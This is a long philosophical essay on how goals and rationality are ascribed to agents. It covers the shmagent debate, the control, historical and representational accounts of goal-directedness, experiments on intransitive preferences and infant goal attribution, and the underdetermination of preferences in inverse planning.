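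Wedgwood can answer part of this, because he combines the norm of truth with norms of rationality that a person can follow before she knows the answer. But critics offer a simpler account. They hold that being true or false is all that is essential to beliefs, and that true beliefs are valuable because they help people get what they want or because morality requires them. The encyclopedia includes Davidson among these critics. He seems to have thought that rationality is essential to belief, but not that belief itself creates an obligation to seek the truth.

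### Whether agency binds the agent

Christine Korsgaard goes further. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that to be an agent is to be guided by certain principles. One requires agents to take the means to their ends. Another is Kant's categorical imperative, roughly the rule that one should act only on principles that could be laws for everyone. She thinks these principles bind people because people can't avoid acting. If so, anyone who has goals is already obliged to be coherent, and even to be moral.

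David Enoch objected in 2006 by comparing agency with chess. The aim of checkmate determines which moves are good, but someone who finds himself at a chessboard has no reason to make good moves unless he has some reason to play chess. Enoch asked why agency should be different. He imagined a "shmagent", a creature as much like an agent as possible without the aims or principles that make something an agent. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that its behaviour falls short of real action, it can reply that it doesn't mind.

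Korsgaard's defenders answer that agents can't opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess. An agent who decides to give up agency exercises it in deciding, and so is still subject to its norms. In *Rationality, Shmationality*, Leffler (2024) replies that this applies only to creatures that are already agents. A sophisticated shmagent that had never been an agent would have nothing to opt out of, and the norms of agency would not seem to apply to it.

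Leffler extends the objection to norms of coherence, such as the principle that a person is irrational if he intends an end, believes a certain means is necessary for it, and doesn't intend the means. Leffler distinguishes between a norm's applying to someone and its having authority over him. Philippa Foot used etiquette to make a similar point. The rules of etiquette apply to a rude guest whether or not he cares about them, but on her view he doesn't have to follow them unless something outside etiquette gives him a reason. In the same way, a man may be irrational by the principle about means and ends without necessarily having any reason to change.

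Some philosophers reply that Korsgaard doesn't need to show that there is a reason to be an agent. Agents might have reasons to act because of what they are, just as parents have duties even if they had no duty to become parents. This is a fair reply to Enoch's question, but it doesn't explain how the nature of agency produces those reasons. The fact that agency is inescapable doesn't explain this either, because being unable to stop doing something, such as humming, doesn't by itself give someone a reason to do it well.

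Enoch's question is much less of a problem for Davidson. On Davidson's view, a completely incoherent creature couldn't ask it, because nothing would count as its wondering whether to be an agent. A shmagent that can ask the question has beliefs, so it must already be largely coherent. It may still want to know why it should be more coherent than it is. Davidson's account of what it takes to have beliefs and desires doesn't require an answer, because creatures with goals could all be largely coherent even if none of them had any reason to be.

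## The view that goals can be identified without assuming rationality

If observers can identify goals without the rationality assumption, it hardly matters whether that assumption is a norm. An engineer can find out which ship a homing torpedo is chasing by changing the ships' courses and seeing which one it follows, without asking what it would be sensible for a torpedo to want. Three families of account start from examples like this. Control accounts identify a goal by a pattern in what a system does, historical accounts by how the system came to behave that way, and internal-state accounts by the states inside it that cause its behaviour.

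### Goals as what a system restores

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce its own error.

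Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to something else. They admitted this was vague. Their more precise notion covered only behaviour in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the system does next. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock doesn't, because its movements don't lead to any particular final condition, even though its maker had a purpose.

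Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), held that behaviour is directed to a goal when it matches the circumstances across a range of cases, including cases that did not occur. When a mouse chased by a cat turns left, the turn changes both where the mouse will be and where the cat runs. The two changes match, so the cat still catches the mouse, and they would also have matched if the mouse had turned right.

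The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for plasticity and persistence in behaviour, as Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992). Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same end state by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts when something threatens to prevent that state. For example, water makes up about 90% of a mammal's blood. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water and its muscles how fast they release it, until the proportion returns to normal.

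The attraction of control accounts is that anyone can test for a goal by interfering with a system and seeing what it puts right. Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when its sensor, a metal strip that bends as it cools, falls to 19 °C, and turns the heater off when the strip reaches 21 °C. An observer who doesn't know what the device is for might record the following:

| What the observer does | Sensor | Room | Heater |
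|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a window | Falls to 19 °C | Falls to 19 °C | Comes on until both reach 21 °C |
| Starts with a cold room | 10 °C | 10 °C | Stays on until both reach 21 °C |
| Holds a lamp to the sensor | 25 °C | Falls to 12 °C | Stays off |
| Presses an ice pack to the sensor | 5 °C | Rises to 30 °C | Stays on |

After the first two trials, she would conclude that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at about 20 °C. The trials with the lamp and the ice pack show that she would be wrong. In both cases the heater does what would normally bring the sensor back into range, while the room gets much too cold or much too hot. By the control test, the goal is a certain state of the sensor. But if dirt keeps the switch's contacts apart, the heater stays off however cold the strip gets, so we might say that the goal is only a state of the switch.

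Living things also respond to signs of what matters to them. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, point out that platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clotting, have no receptors for injury. They respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein they reliably meet when a blood vessel is damaged. Hill and his co-authors call such a sign a marker. The control test seems to imply that platelets respond to collagen and that stopping the bleeding is a side effect.

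A control theorist can answer that many animals have more than one indicator of the same thing. A woman who feels cold and finds a lamp under her thermostat will move the lamp, because she has other ways to tell that the room is cold. We could therefore define a system's goal as whatever it restores even when someone interferes with any one of its indicators. Fred Dretske made a related point: an animal that can learn keeps acquiring new signs of food, so no particular sign could be its goal. This definition works for the woman and for most animals, but it implies that the thermostat's goal concerns only its sensor. Dennett might not have objected to this, since he thought a simple thermostat's beliefs were hardly about rooms.

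### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom, and returns there if pushed away. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent, but nobody thinks it is trying to get to the bottom.

Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the marble because they counted behaviour as purposeful only if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and the marble's energy comes from whoever pushed it. But they also classed a bird's soaring as passive, since the energy stays in the air around the bird. Their energy requirement is a bad way to exclude the marble, because it also implies that a gull soaring along a cliff looking for food has no purpose in soaring.

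Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring that the variables governing a system be able to vary independently. Bedau went through several versions of this requirement and found counterexamples to each:

- If a system needs only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the air temperature both affect how it swings.
- If it needs two independent forces that restore the end state, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath qualifies.
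- If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the system that regulates water in the blood fails. Kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.

Nagel's later version required that the balance between disturbance and correction depend on how the system is built, not on the laws of nature alone. His example was a steam engine's governor, whose spinning arms control the engine's speed. If a mechanic unhooks the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the governor's arms. Bedau replied that a marble in a bowl passes this test too, since it no longer returns to the bottom if someone shatters the bowl.

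A small amendment is unlikely to solve this problem, because physicists can describe much of nature as if it had goals. For example, light passing from air into water takes the quickest route between two points, as though it were trying to save time. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel pointed out that classical mechanics can be put in teleological language, in terms of ends and purposes. He also conceded that if nearly every process were goal-directed, the concept would be superfluous.

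Someone might reply that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state. Bedau objects that creatures nobody has discovered would then have no goals. A gambler who has bet on where a marble will stop takes an interest in its end state, but this doesn't give the marble a goal.

### Goals as what a trait was selected for

Defenders of historical accounts exclude the marble by asking why the behaviour occurs. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a system does B for the sake of G if and only if:

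1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The marble tends to roll to the bottom of the bowl, but it doesn't roll because rolling gets it there. It would roll just as readily off the edge of a table. By contrast, squirrels bury nuts today partly because doing so got their ancestors through the winter. Ruth Millikan developed this idea in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), where she held, roughly, that a trait's proper function is the effect that explains why organisms with the trait survived and reproduced.

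Historical accounts also give the expected answer about the thermostat, which is that its goal concerns the room's temperature. Manufacturers went on making thermostats because they kept rooms warm, not because of how far the strip bends. A thermostat with a lamp beside it is therefore failing to achieve its goal.

A history of selection isn't enough to give something a goal, though. People have kept making clocks because clocks show the time, but a clock that runs slow doesn't correct itself. A historical account therefore also needs something like the control test to distinguish a thing's function from its goals.

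This view is also harder to apply to people. No ancestor of the man who collects bus tickets did better because of a desire for serial numbers divisible by seven. Millikan could say that selection favoured the capacity to form new desires, and that the man's desire inherits a function from that capacity. That explanation is reasonable for a taste for a new kind of fruit, but it is hard to see what function the capacity performs when it produces a desire for bus tickets.

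Davidson imagined an even harder case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks to his house and seems to greet his friends, but it has no evolutionary history, so on a purely historical account it has no goals. Davidson agreed that it would have no thoughts, though his reason was that it had never learned any words by using them in the world. Many people will think the copy wants to go home and take this as a reason to look for goals inside the system.

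### Goals as states inside the system

Jerry Fodor holds that wanting something is having a mental representation of it that plays the causal role of a desire. Roughly, the representation combines with beliefs about how to get the thing and causes attempts to get it. What the representation is about depends on what causes it, as in his account of what makes a state mean *dog*.

Dretske explained desire through learning in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A rat's desire for food is an internal state that makes food rewarding, so that a rat in this state is more likely to repeat whatever has just brought it food. If a lever clicks when it delivers a pellet, an experimenter can find out which the rat wants by providing each without the other. The marble has nothing inside it that could count as a desire on either theory. Dretske didn't count the thermostat's strip as a belief, even though it responds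 to temperature and controls the heater, because an engineer set up that connection and the thermostat didn't learn it.

The best argument for these accounts is that they let us discover that a creature is irrational. A rat could want food and go about getting it very badly. On Davidson's view, an observer who saw enough of this behavior would have to stop attributing the desire to the rat. On Fodor's or Dretske's view, she could keep attributing it and conclude that the rat reasons poorly.

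The causal role of desire includes part of Davidson's pattern, since a state that never combined with beliefs about means to produce action wouldn't be a desire. Fodor can accept this as a causal fact. His more serious problem is explaining what a representation is about. The philosopher Tyler Burge suggested that the content of a perceptual belief is its normal cause, so that beliefs normally caused by lions are about lions. Davidson objected in "What Thought Requires" that light from the lion and the stimulation of the eye also cause the belief, and that nothing in nature singles out the lion as what the belief is about. The thermostat raises the same problem, since its heater responds to the room, the strip and the switch.

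Davidson thought that it takes a second person to determine which cause a thought is about. If two people see a lion and also see each other react, the lion is the nearest shared cause of their reactions. Similarly, we could say that a thermostat's goal concerns the room because the room's temperature affects both its metal strip and an observer. But then the goal would depend on having an observer, which defenders of control and internal-state accounts wanted to avoid.

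Fodor had another reason to look for a physical account of content: he argued that psychology cannot be a science if nobody can explain terms like "belief" and "means" in physical terms. Davidson replied with his anomalous monism, on which mental events are physical even if nobody can explain mental terms that way. This removes the threat to psychology, but Fodor's project is still interesting.

### Malfunction and mistakes

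The main objection to all three families is that goals and beliefs can go wrong, and calling them wrong requires a standard. Suppose a spring slips inside the thermostat, which now keeps the room at 27 °C while the dial is set to 20. By the control test, the thermostat's goal is 27 °C and it is achieving that goal perfectly. Bedau makes the general point that a malfunctioning system would count as directed to the wrong goal.

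Rosenblueth and colleagues described a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When he tries to drink a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears his mouth, until the water spills. His behaviour doesn't settle on any end state, yet he clearly wants to drink.

Historical accounts handle the thermostat better, because the slipped spring prevents it from doing what its makers intended. They also apply to misrepresentation. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet is in a state that evolved for catching flies. But the words "intended" and "for" seem to bring back the standard that these accounts were meant to avoid. According to Bedau, control accounts fail because they were meant to be free of values. Hill and colleagues treat normativity as central to goal-directedness, since clotting has to happen at the right time and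 in the right amount, and a clot in the wrong place can block an artery.

A defender of historical accounts can reply that this standard is only norm-relative. A tapeworm's hooks were selected for holding it to the wall of its host's gut. A biologist can report that defective hooks don't do what they were selected for without implying that anyone ought to repair them. Similarly, something can be good for the tapeworm without giving anyone a reason to provide it. Hill and his co-authors call their view normative, but it is compatible with this reply, because they don't connect their norms with obligations or value judgements and they regard those norms as a subject for experiment.

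The reply succeeds against the charge that talk of malfunction involves endorsing a norm, but it doesn't show that there is always one correct standard. In the frog's natural surroundings, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly and nearly every fly was food. Selection alone may therefore not determine whether the frog's state was for catching flies, food or small dark things. If it doesn't, it also doesn't determine whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet.

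### Davidson's monkeys and his fly

Davidson's objection was different: he thought that a creature without beliefs can't make a mistake at all, whatever its organs were selected for. In "What Thought Requires", he describes how a fly escapes a swatter. Behind its wings are two small organs called halteres, which act as gyroscopes and send signals to the wing muscles. Researchers had found that the eyes are apparently connected to the halteres, which lets the fly turn very quickly. Without halteres, it crashes. Davidson took this to show that an animal can respond to its surroundings very accurately without anything that deserves to be called thought.

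He said the same of failures. In his view, an earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken it for food, because the poison only triggered eating. If a trainer teaches an octopus to choose the letter W and it picks a V, its choice doesn't match the trainer's idea of which shapes are alike, but nothing shows that the octopus ever had that idea.

Davidson applied the same argument to his tribe of monkeys and their danger cry. In "The Emergence of Thought" he also describes real monkeys that have different calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and that climb trees, run or hide when they hear one. If a monkey gives the eagle call when a large leaf falls, a biologist can say that the call failed to do what it evolved to do, but on Davidson's view the monkey hasn't made a mistake.

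Davidson is right that failing to perform a function is different from being mistaken, since a heart that stops is not mistaken about anything. But control and historical theorists set out to define goals, and Davidson himself calls the monkeys' behaviour "complex and purposeful" while denying that it comes from beliefs, desires or intentions. He also admits that people have no better way to explain what simple animals do than to speak of their desires, and that we lack a vocabulary for half-formed minds. His objection therefore allows for a kind of purpose that doesn't involve belief.

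Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads Davidson as claiming only that nobody could ever confirm that creatures without language think. That claim would leave open whether the monkey had made a mistake. This reading is hard to reconcile with "The Emergence of Thought", where Davidson writes that dogs "do not have beliefs".

In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues against Davidson that an animal can have reasons without full conceptual thought. She agrees that an animal's reasons are its own only if it can make mistakes, but holds that it can meet this condition within "islands of practical rationality", where it can reason in one kind of situation without being able to transfer the reasoning to others. Sarah Boysen's experiments with chimpanzees seem to fit this description. A chimpanzee had to point to the smaller of two amounts of sweets to receive the larger.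 The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger amount when they could see the sweets, but did much better when Boysen used numerals instead. It is hard to describe this without saying that they had a reason to choose the smaller number and could act on it only in some conditions.

### The same concept, or a thinner one

If thermostats and platelets have goals, it would be useful to know what else an agent needs. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for the answer in how a system processes information. A Class I system has no memory. A Class II system has memory, but the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs stays fixed. In a Class III system the rule itself changes in response to what the system has done:

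Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

Here I is the input, R the output, ε random noise, T the current rule and G how the rule changes. On this proposal, only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. This excludes thermostats without reference to rationality.

However, Kagan and colleagues classify thermostats inconsistently. They put on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use both names for a device that switches fully on or off. In their simulation, the switch goes on and off at a fixed rhythm whatever the input, so it behaves more like a timer. The thermostat in the table belongs in Class II, because at 20 °C its heater may be on or off depending on whether the sensor was last at 19 or at 21. It does not reach Class III, but an electrical component that adjusts its own sensitivity does. Even a perfect test of this kind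 would show only that something might be an agent, not what it wants.

There may also be no single property for such a test to detect. Agency may not be a natural kind, a category that exists regardless of people's interests. Derek Parfit thought that whether someone is the same person as before consists in other facts, such as memory and continuity of character, and that someone who knew all of these would have nothing further to discover. Whether something is an agent may similarly consist in facts about how it processes information, represents itself and selects its actions. On a looser view, a category is natural if it is useful in science, and by that standard agency would qualify as easily as many biological categories. But if agency is not a natural kind in the stricter sense, it is a mistake to ask which of the three families is right about what goals really are. We can still ask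 whether their definitions match what people mean when they say that somebody wants something.

Control accounts can explain much of how an observer identifies the goal of the cat at the door. If someone blocks the door and the cat tries the window, it is probably trying to get to the garden. If the dog comes in another way and the cat leaves the door to meet it, the cat was probably waiting for the dog. The observer can find this out by interfering and watching, much as she did with the thermostat.

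Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother. Since they were the same person, nobody could move one without the other to see which he followed. The distinction between the two goals depends on what he believed and what he would have done if he had learned the truth. By contrast, if a torpedo is chasing a ship that is both the flagship and the oldest in the fleet, there is no further question about which of these it is after. Control accounts therefore define a thinner concept of a goal than the one we apply to Oedipus. So do historical accounts, since selection cannot favour catching one thing over another if the two always occur together.

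Fodor's account is the only one of these that clearly aims at the thicker concept. He can say that Oedipus had two mental representations of one woman, as a person may know two names for one city, and that only one of them played the role of a desire. This would distinguish the desires without assuming that Oedipus was rational. But Fodor still has to explain what makes one representation mean *my mother*, and Davidson would say that its meaning depends on the conclusions Oedipus would draw from it. An observer can identify the thermostat's goal without assuming that it is rational, but can do the same for Oedipus only if Fodor can give a different answer.

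## How much rationality ascription needs

Unless Fodor's project succeeds, anyone who ascribes desires to Oedipus has to assume that he was somewhat rational. Philosophers who accept this disagree about how much rationality is needed. Some require perfect logic, while others require only that an agent occasionally draw an obvious conclusion.

### From perfect coherence to minimal rationality

The hard line that Stich described sets the most demanding standard, perfect coherence, which nobody meets. Someone who checked their beliefs about a hundred separate matters for consistency by going through every possibility would have to consider about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued that because of limits like this, no creature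 with a finite brain could be perfectly coherent, so perfect coherence can't be a condition for having beliefs.

Cherniak held that an agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would apparently serve her desires, and do some of the things that make sense given her beliefs and desires. A man who believes that the shop closes at five and that it is now half past five may still set off to buy milk. On Cherniak's view, we can ascribe both beliefs to him and say that he didn't put them together. If he never put any two beliefs together, we would have no grounds for ascribing beliefs to him.

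In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed a standard between these two. His principle of humanity tells an interpreter to assume that other people's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world much as her own are, so that she expects the mistakes she would make in their place. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and remarks that the man with a martini is a philosopher. He can see a man drinking from a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man isn't a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher out in the garden. An interpreter who wanted only to make Paul's remark true would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. An interpreter who followed the principle of humanity would conclude, surely rightly, that Paul has made a natural mistake about the man in front of him.

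The logician Gottlob Frege published axioms for arithmetic that turned out to be inconsistent, but as Ludwig points out, nobody thinks he was irrational for missing the contradiction. If belief required perfect coherence, we couldn't say that Frege believed his own axioms. We can say so under the principle of humanity, because most people would have missed the contradiction too. Cherniak's condition allows this too, and it also lets us ascribe beliefs to creatures whose mistakes we would never make.

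Cherniak imagined people who find our easy inferences hard and our hard ones easy. They might see at once that a difficult theorem follows from some axioms, but struggle to get from "It is cold and wet" to "It is wet". Ludwig doubts that this makes sense, because someone who can't draw the second conclusion doesn't have the concept *and*, so he can't have the complicated beliefs that involve it. If Ludwig is right, not just any set of correct inferences is enough for agency. An agent must be able to make certain inferences for each concept it has, though perhaps only a few.

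In *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, Jackman argues that Davidson relied on two incompatible standards of rationality. "Robust" rationality includes everything we would consider rational, such as consistency, beliefs that fit the evidence and appropriate desires. "Minimal" rationality includes only the inferences that minds are in fact always disposed to make. Jackman suspects that even the principle of humanity requires too much, since we can understand people who miss inferences that a typical person would make.

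Jackman tests both standards on an imaginary brain scanner that reports what people believe. Suppose it reports that a woman believes rhubarb is nourishing, although some remote consequence of her other beliefs implies that it isn't. This combination violates robust rationality, but that is hardly a reason to distrust the scanner, because people often contradict themselves in this way. A report that violated minimal rationality would be a reason to distrust it, but engineers might be able to build a scanner that never gave such a report. The philosopher Brian Loar listed fifteen simple logical constraints, such as that someone who believes that neither p nor q is true doesn't also believe p. Loar thought that the organization of a brain could satisfy these constraints, in which case they would be part of a physical description of it. Jackman concludes that interpreters don't have to enforce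 the robust standard and that nothing prevents a physical theory from including the minimal one.

Davidson could answer that an interpreter can treat every departure from robust rationality as some evidence against her interpretation, and abandon it only when there are too many. This seems closer to what interpreters do, but, as with delusions, it leaves open how many departures are too many.

### What people do when they bet

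Davidson tried to measure rationality before he made it a condition for having a mind. At Stanford in the 1950s, he ran betting experiments with Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, explains that economists had usually assumed that people know the true odds of a bet. The Stanford team wanted to work out, from a person's choices alone, both how likely he thought an event was and how much he valued each outcome.

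Davidson and his colleagues used Ramsey's method, which starts with an event that nobody cares about in itself. To produce one, they threw a die marked with nonsense syllables. Harnay and Rème (2017), in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, report that this didn't entirely work. Participants became attached to particular syllables, for instance when the same one came up three times in a row, and a run of wins or losses made them optimistic or pessimistic about later bets. The team responded by postponing the payments, using three dice and changing the die after each toss. The effect of language was harder to remove. The psychologist Ward Edwards had asked whether people respond differently to a bet when the experimenter mentions the possible loss before the possible gain. Davidson later observed that two descriptions of the same option can produce quite different choices, which gave him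 another reason to include meaning in a theory of choice.

The method assumes that people maximize expected value, and that their preferences are transitive and don't change during the test. Lee stresses that in 1957 Davidson and his colleagues treated these assumptions as a simplified model that could turn out to be false. She compares them to the frictionless plane, which helps physicists study motion although no real surface is frictionless. The sociologist Max Weber had recommended the same approach to the study of society. To explain a panic on the stock exchange, he would first work out what investors would have done if they had stayed calm, and then use their emotions to explain why they acted differently. On this approach, an observer can start by assuming perfect rationality without believing that anyone is perfectly rational.

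Davidson also ran an experiment with the psychologist Merrill Carlsmith in which people made the same choices repeatedly over several sessions. At first some of their preferences were circular (they preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A), but these circles gradually disappeared. After six sessions every participant was close to perfectly consistent, although no one had been rewarded or given feedback. When Davidson pooled all of a person's choices and counted the option chosen more often as the real preference, almost no inconsistencies remained. The results contradicted Ramsey's theory, since merely making choices seemed to change later ones. Davidson couldn't find a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

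### Whether anyone's preferences go in circles

The psychologist Amos Tversky set out in 1969 to produce circular preferences on purpose. He offered people five gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning than the one before and a slightly smaller prize. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reprint some of his data. The last column shows one participant's choices:

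| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | How often he chose it over the next gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | 75% |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | 85% |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | 80% |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | 85% |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | |

He usually preferred each gamble to the next, so we would expect him to prefer the first to the last, but he chose the first only 15% of the time when offered those two. Tversky proposed that people ignore a small difference in the chance of winning and take the bigger prize, but take the better chance when the difference is larger.

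Tversky began with eighteen students and brought back the eight whose choices in a first session matched his prediction. These eight chose between every pair of gambles twenty times over five weekly sessions, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for money. Tversky concluded that five of the eight had intransitive preferences. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected a mistake in his statistics and found a significant result for only one student.

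In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober made a more basic objection. Tversky had counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if he chose it more than half the time. But if someone's preferences change from day to day, his majority choices can form a circle even though his preferences never do. They imagine a student who meets his adviser on campus three times a week. Over many meetings, the adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She always picks whichever place is nearer, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days, so her ranking changes with the building but is transitive on any given day.

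This explanation has limits, and the limits can be tested. Whenever she ranks A above B and B above C, she must also rank A above C. If P(A, B) is the proportion of occasions on which she chooses A over B, it follows that:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

The adviser just passes, since two-thirds plus two-thirds minus one-third is exactly 1. Tversky's participant fails with 1.15, because he chose *a* over *c* 70% of the time, *c* over *e* 60% of the time and *a* over *e* 15% of the time. But he made only twenty choices for each pair, so the result could be partly luck. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 sets of group data from earlier studies. Twelve fell outside the limits, but only four of these violations were statistically significant, which is no more than chance would produce.

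Ranyard and colleagues report that changing but transitive preferences explained the choices of at least six of Tversky's eight participants well, but that a 2014 reanalysis using different statistics found strong evidence against this explanation for three of the eight. Across four repetitions of the experiment, they report strong evidence against it for about a quarter of the participants. However, *Risky decision making* notes that several recent attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern failed. The most likely conclusion is that most people's preferences among these gambles are transitive at any given moment, but that a minority have cyclic preferences.

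### Why both sides cite the same experiments

Davidson came to think that his experiment with Carlsmith supported the view that agents must be rational. If inconsistencies fade without any teaching, he argued, we tend to conclude that they were never real and attribute them to failures of perception or execution. He thought the experiment showed how easily we can interpret people's choices as following a consistent pattern. He also thought it was unclear what could ever convince us that someone preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at one time.

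Lee thinks Davidson drew the wrong lesson when his model made some false predictions. He could have improved the model, as physicists do when they add friction, but instead he declared its assumptions necessary, which protected them from evidence. She also points out that the Stanford method could not detect some kinds of irrationality. If a person chose one bet on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the experimenters recorded him as indifferent between them. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later discovered that people often reverse their choice between two gambles when an experimenter describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. The Stanford experimenters would have recorded this reversal as indifference.

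Kahneman and Tversky could recognize the reversal without inferring beliefs from choices, because they told participants the odds and assumed that participants believed them. They were still interpreting participants charitably, since they had to assume that people understood the question, trusted the experimenter and would rather win money than lose it.

Ludwig defends the rationality assumption against experiments on reasoning. In one famous task, people see four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right answer is E and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 5. Ludwig replies that psychologists can call this a mistake only because they already assume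 that the participants understand the rule and are trying to test it. People may also read more into the rule than it says, and they usually see their mistake when somebody explains it. He borrows a comparison from Ernest Sosa, who likened calling people irrational because of such results to calling them blind because their eyesight falls short of some superhuman standard.

Ludwig is right that these experiments couldn't show that a thoroughly irrational creature has goals, because everyone who took part was reasonable enough to follow instructions. But the results count against a strict requirement of rationality. Even if the participant in the table really had circular preferences, we would have no trouble saying what he wanted. He wanted a big prize and a good chance of winning it, and he combined the two badly. So transitive preferences can't be necessary for having goals, even if they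 are necessary for assigning consistent numbers to a person's desires.

### What observers expect of an agent

Psychologists have also studied the people who ascribe goals. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), György Gergely and colleagues showed infants an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a large one. They then removed the barrier, and the small circle either went straight to the large one or made the same jump over empty space. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, and these infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. A second group, who had first watched the same jump when the barrier wasn't in the way, did not look longer at it in the test, which suggests that they had never seen any purpose in it.

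The result suggests that one-year-olds expect a thing with a goal to reach it efficiently. In 1999 Gergely Csibra and colleagues found the same expectation at nine months but not at six. Shari Liu and colleagues reported in 2017 that ten-month-olds who had watched a figure clear a higher obstacle for one target than for another expected it to prefer the first target. But in a 2011 study by Markus Paulus and colleagues, nine-month-olds watched a figure repeatedly take a long path to its goal because a shorter one was blocked. When the short path opened, the infants still looked towards the long one, as though they expected the figure to do what it had done before. Infants may therefore use several things to predict behaviour, including efficiency and habit.

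Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum built a mathematical model of how adults do it, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). A planner starts with a goal and works out a route. An observer starts with the route and works back to the goal, using Bayes's rule:

P(goal | route) ∝ P(route | goal) × P(goal)

To apply the rule, she needs to know how likely someone with a given goal is to take a given route. Baker and colleagues assumed that people usually take efficient steps but sometimes take poor ones at random. Suppose a man is equally likely to be going to the library or the café, and people turn towards the place they want nine times out of ten. If he turns towards the library, the probability that he is going there rises from 50% to 90%, and a second such turn raises it to nearly 99%. If people turned the right way only six times out of ten, the same two turns would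 raise the probability to about 69%.

Participants watched a figure move around a simple map and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three places. Their ratings had a correlation of about 0.98 with those of the version of the model in which the figure could change goals. This is good evidence that people can infer goals as if they assumed rough efficiency, at least on simple maps where almost everybody agrees about the shortest route.

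But random errors are a poor model of many human mistakes. A woman who wants to eat less sugar may buy a doughnut every time she passes the bakery. An observer who expects only random lapses will grow more confident that she doesn't want to eat less sugar. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore built models that infer a person's preferences together with particular weaknesses, such as valuing immediate pleasures too highly. Observers who use these models assume that the woman goes wrong in certain ways, rather than that she acts efficiently.

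If the observer instead assumed that people turn the wrong way nine times out of ten, he would conclude that a man who turned towards the library almost certainly wanted to go to the café. The rule works just as well but gives the opposite answer, and the arithmetic doesn't show which assumption is right.

### An agent that always turns left

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour can't settle the matter either, even together with a preference for simple explanations. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them. They split an agent into a reward function R, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's intelligence, biases and bad habits. An explanation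 of the agent's behaviour, π, is any pair for which:

p(R) = π

Imagine an agent that turns left at every junction. Its behaviour fits at least three explanations:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left is worth 1, right is worth 0 | Takes the option worth most | Turns left |
| Left is worth −1, right is worth 0 | Takes the option worth least | Turns left |
| Nothing: both are worth 0 | Turns left whatever the options are worth | Turns left |

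Suppose three agents turn left at every junction. The first is rational and wants to go left. The second wants to go right, or at least to avoid going left, but perversely does the opposite of what it wants. The third has no goal, only a fixed habit. Watching them for longer won't tell us which is which, because they always behave identically. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to help them. A helper should send the first left and the second right, and it makes no difference to the third where it is sent.

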